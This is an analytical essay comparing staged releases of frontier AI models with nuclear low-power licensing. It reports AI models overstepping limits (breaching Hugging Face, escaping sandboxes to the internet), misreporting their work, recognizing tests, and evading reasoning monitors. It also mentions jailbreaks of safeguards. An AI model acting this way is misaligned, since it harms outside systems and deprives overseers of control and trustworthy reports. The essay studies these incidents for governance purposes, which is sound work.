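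## Which approvals of AI systems resemble a low-power license?

The low-power licenses at Shoreham and Seabrook shared four features: a cap on activity, an important unresolved issue, a separate later decision on full power, and a decision-maker other than the applicant. At Seabrook, the Commission also required money to be set aside for shutting the plant down.

AI developers also release their products in steps, some of which share these features. The closest cases involve large general-purpose models like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. It can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model. American companies have needed no federal license for either.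 Most of the limits come from the developers' own safety frameworks, in which they promise precautions as their models become more dangerous.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of ability, High and Critical, in dangerous fields such as hacking. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who make the final decision. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

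*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI needed a response sixteen months later. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. It then tightened its controls while it was still developing the model. The NRC also changed its rules late, but it had sixteen written emergency planning standards before the owners of Shoreham or Seabrook asked to start their reactors.

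By November, OpenAI was describing its process as three stages (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. During external deployment, customers can use it too. Each stage limits what the model can reach, and the model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. This is the closest any developer comes to the sequence of fuel loading, low power and full power.

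OpenAI also has a written rule for stopping work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the training and testing of OpenAI's stronger models for signs such as data theft or unauthorized access. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page three teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

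A rule of this kind depends on the people who apply it. Seabrook's operators had an equally clear limit and kept a test running past it, with NRC inspectors in the room. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Their access resembles that of the NRC's inspectors, but the NRC could also keep Seabrook shut until the company had corrected its mistakes. OpenAI's own reviewers decide whether a model advances, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

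### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's early policy came closer to a binding limit. It defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organization in Oxford. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

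Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," because if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

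This is a strong argument for having an outside body decide. LILCO never had to worry that a less careful utility would start an unlicensed reactor and take its customers, because the NRC's rules bound every owner. Anthropic similarly concludes that third parties should govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. In the meantime, Anthropic's own promises depend partly on what other developers do, a condition the NRC would not have accepted from an applicant.

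The policy limits access by user. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and exempts some trusted users from them. OpenAI similarly opened GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Both companies give a few users more access than the public gets, whereas a low-power license restricted everyone, including the utility's own engineers.

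Anthropic gives internal use of AI models more attention than one might expect in a policy about public risk. It warns that models used widely inside an AI company could sabotage the training of their successors, or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It promises to describe its models' abilities and its monitoring in published Risk Reports. If its models could automate AI research, it also plans to log all critical development work and have at least one outside expert review its reports. Its recommendations for the industry go further and would restrict what even a chief executive could do with an internal model.

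The point at which the stricter measures apply is hard to measure. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Anthropic would then have to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Seabrook's engineers struggled to measure three percent power, but they were measuring heat, a physical quantity. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, and such thresholds would be true intermediate stages.

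Companies can revise these documents when they like. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The NRC also changed its rules to help particular plants, but it had to publish the changes, and opponents could challenge them in court.

### What governments can decide

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold.

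These powers resemble the NRC's authority over a reactor that is already running. The European Commission can stop a model after its release, but a developer does not need permission to release one, and the act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes, for the Commission's code of practice, how the company assesses and reduces the largest risks, which may help the Commission decide what to investigate.

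China comes closer to requiring prior approval. Since 2023, companies offering many generative AI services to the public there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities first, although much of that review concerns the content of the services' answers.

The United States government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so companies can release models without signing it and cannot lose permission to do so by violating it.

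State laws do bind developers, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is more than the federal government requires. Where a state requires outside audits, an auditor can find that a company broke its promises, but that finding blocks a release only if the law says so.

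GovAI notes that the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. This resembles the NRC's 1987 rule on utility plans, except that the NRC still had to approve a company's plan before the reactor could run at full power. California's law penalizes a company for breaking its framework but does not require the state to approve the framework.

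### Feature by feature

The table compares these arrangements with Seabrook's license of May 1989.

| Arrangement | Cap on activity | Open issue named | Separate later decision | Outside decider | Money for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabrook's low-power license | Five percent of rated power and 0.75 effective full-power hours | Yes, evacuation | Full-power license | Yes, the NRC | $72.1 million |
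| OpenAI's stages | Sandbox, then staff, then customers | Sometimes | Safety review at each stage | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Fewer filters for trusted users only | Partly, in Risk Reports | Repeated Risk Reports | No, outside review only | A general promise in 2023 |
| EU AI Act | None before release | Partly, in developers' documents | Commission can step in after release | Yes, after release | No |
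| White House accord | None | No | No | No, auditor only | No |
| California's act | None | Partly, in published frameworks | No | No | No |

Caps on access are the easiest feature to find, and a company can impose one on its own. It is harder to establish whether the later decision is really open. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to its first customers, it also said it would extend access to everyone approved for that program over the coming weeks. The company could still have changed its mind, but it had announced the wider access as a plan. LILCO probably expected to get its later licenses too, but the NRC had said explicitly that it was not promising them.

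In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI told the public what it did not know, which is a good example of a named issue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. The company both raised the question and answered it, and nobody outside had a right to a hearing in between.

Of the features of a low-power license, money set aside for stopping is the rarest in approvals of AI systems. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training or delay a release. That promise covered the owner's lost income, which Seabrook's fund did not. But Anthropic named no sum and no third party to guarantee it. Seabrook's owners had offered similarly loose assurances before the Commission insisted on a surety.

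### Proposals for AI licenses

Several researchers have proposed giving governments the decision. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested requiring a license to deploy the most dangerous models widely, and possibly another to develop them. They argued for starting before deployment because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies test and use models internally first, and some models may have large effects without ever going on sale. They thought licensing would be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

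Their closest comparison to a low-power license came from aviation. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and it flies under restrictions. They also proposed four levels of risk, each treated differently. A model with no known severe risk but notable uncertainty would face careful monitoring and limits on who could receive its weights. Regulators could lift the extra restrictions after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of danger.

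That is an intermediate stage, though a lack of reported problems would count as evidence in the developer's favor. Twelve months without reported problems are informative if many people have used the model in many ways, but much less so if only a few selected customers have.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a fuller sequence, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft:

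1. Before training a model above a certain size, a company would need a Training Authorization, based on its timeline, its forecast of the model's abilities and its agreed security measures.
2. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for legal release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results.
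4. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions for its use.

The Training Authorization is the nearest equivalent to a low-power license in this literature. An outside body would grant it, and it would permit a limited activity and leave the decision on release for later. Its list of requirements would also put the unresolved issues in writing, which the NRC did well and AI developers do unevenly. Its weakness is that, in the second step, the regulator would be setting the standard while the company was spending heavily on the model. The NRC loosened its own rules for plants in that position. It would be safer to settle the main requirements before training and use the second step only for details.

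Salvador listed unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, as a major challenge for this scheme. The public would have noticed if LILCO had run Shoreham commercially without a license, but a company could use an unapproved model for its own research with few outward signs. Regulators would therefore need inspectors or whistleblowers to detect companies that go beyond the first permission without getting the second.

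Later proposals also use separate gates. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes rules that tighten over time. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, and might eventually need approval for them. Regulators could then use independent tests to decide on release. If the results were poor, they could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards instead of refusing release. Belfield would enforce the rules by controlling access to advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train such models.

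Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discussed separate controls on training AI models, selling access to them and publishing their weights. They drew partly on the NRC's separate permits for building and running a reactor. Writing mainly about American law, they concluded that Congress would have to pass a statute and that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI. Shoreham's history supports the concern about speed, since a developer can release several models in the two years that LILCO waited for its low-power license. They also advised regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A training license that did not address this could let a company argue later that it had been promised the right to release its model.

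One objection to all of these schemes is that regulators know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules yet. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues this and recommends beginning with broad principles and close supervision. That may be right, but a broad principle such as "be safe" makes it hard to identify the unresolved issue. At Shoreham, everyone knew the missing item was an emergency plan because a rule required one. Regulators working from principles could still make each developer list what it has not yet shown, which would recover much of the benefit of detailed rules.

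By November 2026 a developer was also asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for an AI law and wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Most of the stages described here depend on developers being willing to do so.

### Where the comparison breaks down

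Stopping after a limited AI release should be physically easier than stopping after low-power testing, which left Shoreham radioactive and much more expensive to close. A developer that ends a trial can switch off access, lock away or delete the weights, and immediately use its computers for other work.

Publishing the weights removes this advantage, because the developer cannot take back other people's copies, and an order from the European Commission to withdraw the model would not reach every computer that holds one. Theft of the weights has the same result. Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, which means not publishing its weights until doing so appears safe enough. Shoreham's contamination, by contrast, stayed on the site until workers removed it. A licensing scheme modeled on the NRC's would therefore need its strictest approval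 step between selling access and publishing weights.

Limited releases also bring in customers, which low-power testing did not. Shoreham supplied only a little electricity during its tests, and nobody depended on it. Businesses can build products on a model while access is still restricted, so they lose something if the developer withdraws it. Anderljung and colleagues warned developers against uses in which sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. In 1991 a federal court left Seabrook running partly because a shutdown would be disruptive. Withdrawing a model could become similarly disruptive while its release is still limited.

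The caps also reduce risk differently. The limit on power made the reactor itself less dangerous, because less decay heat meant slower accidents. A limit on the number of users makes harm much less likely, but the model is just as capable for anyone who has access, including a criminal. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use it for a serious crime. A release to 1,000 people chosen at random has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and a release to 20 million would include about 200. Vetting the customers reduces the risk further.

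A cap on users does not prevent harm that comes from the model's own actions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had no outside customers yet, and no regulator had to approve OpenAI's tests of it. A reactor could do little harm before its first chain reaction, but a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

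Limited AI releases are more useful than low-power tests in one respect. LILCO's tests at five percent power could not show whether Long Island could be evacuated. The open question about a model is often how people will misuse it or how it will behave in practice, and limited use gives some evidence on both. But that evidence can settle a question only if somebody wrote the question down beforehand. Suffolk County and Massachusetts knew which finding the NRC still had to make, and they contested it for years. When a developer gives selected customers access to a model without stating what it is waiting to learn, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer later widened access because it had an answer or because the trial period had ended.

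## Have limited AI releases led to full release or to real stops?

Most publicly known limited AI releases have led to wider ones, usually within a few months and with some restrictions kept. Companies have also held models back. A developer can refuse to release a model, delay it until it has fixed a fault, or release it under conditions. These outcomes are fairly easy to tell apart with a reactor, because Shoreham and Seabrook were single machines and the NRC eventually ruled on each. An AI company releases new models every few months, so it can drop one permanently and soon sell a successor with more of the ability that caused the concern. It is therefore useful to ask of each case whether the public got a comparable model, and on what terms.

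| Case | Limit | Main concern | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Smaller versions only | Misuse of generated text | OpenAI | Full model published after about nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations only | Hacking | Anthropic | Similar model sold with filters about two months later |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No access for any customer | Foreign access | US Commerce Department | Order lifted after 18 days |
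| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some internal work paused, then restricted hacking help | Hacking | OpenAI | Release 27 days after the first warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned release called off | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | OpenAI | Successor released about seven weeks later |

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, a larger one in May, and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI planned to release the full model, with 1,558 million, a few months later, but said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. Neither did, and OpenAI published the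 full model on November 5.

This was close to a low-power license in form. The limit, the concern behind it and the later decision were all public, and OpenAI had described the kind of evidence that would make it reconsider, which companies have seldom done since. But OpenAI itself judged that evidence, and the limit was becoming less effective. By August, according to VentureBeat, the company had spoken with five organizations that had replicated GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since the summer, but said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to study.

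By that point, withholding the full model would have protected very little. OpenAI had published the weights at every stage, so it could not recall the earlier versions, and the full model was only twice the size of the August one. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported in its headline that the model was "out now". The delay gave researchers nine months to prepare for the full model, but anyone able to copy the work could already put it to the worst uses OpenAI had feared.

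### Claude Mythos and the filtered version

Anthropic was stricter seven years later, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision unusual. Anthropic gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among them, with more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling.

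WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, quoted Anthropic's statement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available." It also quoted Anthropic's eventual goal, which was for its users to deploy models of that class safely and at scale. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and released two successors in June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 offered ordinary customers the same class of ability, with safeguards that block or limit its work in areas such as hacking and biology.

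The same arrangement was in place in late November 2026. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model and says the difference is whether the safeguards step in. By then Anthropic had expanded the vetted group, adding about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing and later letting security teams and life scientists apply for access through two verification programs. Customers of the Mythos models also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

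This is a release with conditions, and the main one, that nobody gets the hacking ability without vetting, has lasted more than seven months. But the restriction now depends more on the filters than on which model a customer can use. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations could use, was 61.7 percent. Its score for Opus 5.5, which it sells to the public, was 67.6 percent with the safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can therefore buy a model with more hacking ability than one Anthropic had restricted, but they can't use that ability unless they get past the safeguards, which people sometimes do.

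### Eighteen days without Fable

A report of that kind seems to have caused the only government-imposed stop in the table. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic turned off both models for every customer that night, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company did so to ensure it complied, and that a US official had confirmed the department's letter.

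RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also relayed reports that Amazon had told the Trump administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that unlocked Mythos 5. If the reports are right, the warning came from a company whose cloud division belonged to Project Glasswing. That would support limited access, since a partner would have found the weakness while few people had the unfiltered model.

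On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models or to give foreigners access to them. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It returned Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations after the government approved.

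The episode showed that the US government could stop a model that no law had required it to approve. But the order depended on the user's nationality rather than on the model's safeguards, and an American with the same jailbreak would have posed much the same danger. The government also did not keep a permanent say in what Anthropic released. Lutnick's letter freed "the Mythos or Fable models" in general, and the company has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

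The NRC had tied Seabrook's restart to a list of specific corrections. At Anthropic the public learned much less about what ended the stop.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case because the company published an account at each step. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might be at the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

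When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and had turned them into working attacks. In the same post, it judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the released model the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed.

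OpenAI cited two main test results as reasons for its confidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in a set designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test whether Astra would repeat the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

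The improvement is large, but 91.5 percent leaves a gap. If an attacker could try ten such requests, and each had an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

For Sol the same calculation gives more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's refusals are only one layer, since separate classifiers also check requests and answers. Still, the figure helps explain why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. It first gave advanced hacking help only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and installed monitors that could halt a task if the model seemed to be acting without authority.

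The company described these limits as temporary from the start. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to loosen them as it learned. The release soon widened somewhat. By September 29, OpenAI (2026) had extended the model's safety documentation to cover "dots", agents powered by Astra that run all the time. The limited release of GPT-6 Cyber followed in November.

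Some limits also tightened. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it set stricter defaults on risky hacking requests than GPT-6 Astra had. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this restricted some legitimate research and made the new models less useful for permitted security work. OpenAI tightened the defaults because the model's abilities had jumped. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It failed against fully protected targets, and no model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

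OpenAI's leaders made all of these decisions. The 27 days were a real delay, and the company could describe in detail the work it did during them. But the September 1 designation and the finding that the safeguards were sufficient came out together, so outsiders had two days to examine both before the release began.

### The release that OpenAI called off

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a refusal. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but held it back in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with the model at "staying within scope and authorization", or with how it reported its work to users. Press accounts differed on whether the release was cancelled or postponed. Bloomberg's title describes it as scrapped, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread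 security worries*, expected delays to the launch.

OpenAI never released that model, but about seven weeks later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. On the same day, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI newsletter writer thezvi, quotes passages from the report. According to those passages, the new model and its smaller version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

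Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra may have reported much less reliably than the released model, and its other fault, a tendency to exceed its authority, was probably more dangerous. OpenAI is also investigating the released model's omissions. But it released a model that was worse at reporting than its predecessor, so the standard it applied in September was not fixed.

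The newsletter also doubted the tests because GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, so the new model may behave worse outside tests even if the two models' scores are equal. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI relies on such monitors to catch unauthorized actions. The writer concluded that OpenAI's precautions were real but probably insufficient for the cases that matter most. This judgment concerns future models as much as GPT-6.2, and no known incident has confirmed it.

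OpenAI added conditions before it widened use of GPT-6.2 Astra inside the company. Astra is the first model it has released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning it can help build better AI. The company improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is still the best evidence that a developer can act on a fault that emerges late in development. As at Seabrook, the problem came to light early. OpenAI found it before customers had the model, when dropping it cost less. OpenAI dropped one version, and users faced a delay of weeks while they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

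### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped work on models that were far from release. The first pause followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the models had also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources toward safety.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then let them resume case by case. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful actions, often with tools, so it gives a capable model many chances to try something harmful. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned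 run and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold. It moved safety research to the secure systems first and wrote that the changes had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, once the new security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Twenty-three days later, in another failure, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models.

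This time the company used the pause to attack its own defenses, setting teams of AI agents to break out of their closed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access for training, and resumed it on October 1 after 11 days. It told the public about this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

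The pauses were genuine stops, in which OpenAI halted work, found faults and tightened its rules before resuming. Their weakness is that OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. The stricter controls of August did not prevent the escape in September. The day before the October announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

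Seabrook's managers, by contrast, could not decide for themselves that their corrections were sufficient. This matters more than how long each stop lasted, since retraining operators takes longer than patching software.

The September pause also seems not to have affected paying customers. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, which suggests that it had stopped those and not customer access. During the pause, it added its always-on agents to Astra's safety documentation. A company can halt its research and still earn money from a model it has already released, so a pause of a week or two is much easier to bear than it would have been for LILCO, whose reactor had never earned anything.

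### Money and rivals

The clearest evidence of commercial pressure is a change to Anthropic's written safety policy. In February 2026, the company removed its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now explicitly depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are.

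Anthropic's argument against stopping while others continue has some force, but it would excuse almost any release by a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors, and most companies think that.

Two months later, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public. The lost promise may still have mattered, because Anthropic believed its model was well ahead of others at hacking, and a company in the lead gives up less by waiting. The Mythos case is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were already selling the same ability without filters. Anthropic has not yet faced that choice, partly because OpenAI also reserves its strongest hacking help for vetted users.

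The pressures on OpenAI are easier to date. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic was due to go public, and Bloomberg described the two companies as locked in a heated battle for business customers. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the following year. It priced the new model 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra, advertised that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and offered businesses more work for less money in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

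The suspicious timing does not prove much. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned GPT-6.1 for October, so a November release was already late by its own schedule. A company that launches something nearly every month will often do so close to a rival's important date. Evidence that OpenAI skipped or shortened a safeguard to meet the date would be stronger, but nothing public shows this. The closest thing to it is the model's weaker reporting of its own work, a fault OpenAI knew about and was still investigating when it released the model.

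OpenAI withheld its planned flagship during this contest and while it was courting investors. This is some evidence of restraint, since the decision put the company at a disadvantage. But investors might also have punished a release that went badly, especially after the Hugging Face breach, so caution and commercial interest may have pointed the same way. The two motives are hard to separate whenever a stop is short. A long stop, kept up while a competitor profited from the same ability, would be stronger evidence of restraint, but there was no such case up to December 2026.

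An AI developer has less reason than LILCO had to push a flawed product through, because it can reuse the research and data for its next model. But it cannot easily give up its place in the sequence of releases. This may be why developers have been willing to cancel a version or delay a launch by weeks, but not to keep a whole class of model off the market.

### The cases nobody hears about

Almost everything known about these episodes comes from the companies involved, and the gaps in that record affect the pattern in both directions. Real stops may be more common than the public cases suggest, because a developer that abandons a model early for behaving badly in training has no need to announce it. The record also lacks releases that should have had a limited stage but went straight to customers, because nothing about them looked unusual at the time.

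Companies also have reasons to publicize the middle kind of case, in which they warn of a danger, add safeguards and then release. Such an announcement advertises both the model's power and the developer's care. GPT-2 was famous in 2019 largely because OpenAI had withheld it. An honest company would publish much the same announcement, so this incentive is a reason to give less weight to the number of such cases, but not to doubt any particular one.

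OpenAI's own review shows how much an early account can leave out. In August, the company acknowledged breaches at Hugging Face and four other services. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Many of those incidents were probably minor, and the company disclosed them voluntarily. But anyone who judged the limited stage of these models in August would have badly underestimated how often the agents had exceeded their limits.

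The table also has only five cases, and in none of them did a developer or a government keep a comparable model off the market for good. If each had a 45 percent chance of ending that way, the probability of seeing no such ending would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent, so the record is still compatible with a refusal rate well above one in three. For the roughly fifty reactors that went from low-power to full-power licenses, the same reasoning rules out a refusal rate above about 6 percent. The five AI cases show even less than this calculation suggests because they are not independent. OpenAI decided three of them, and the Commerce Department's order covered the successor to the model in another.
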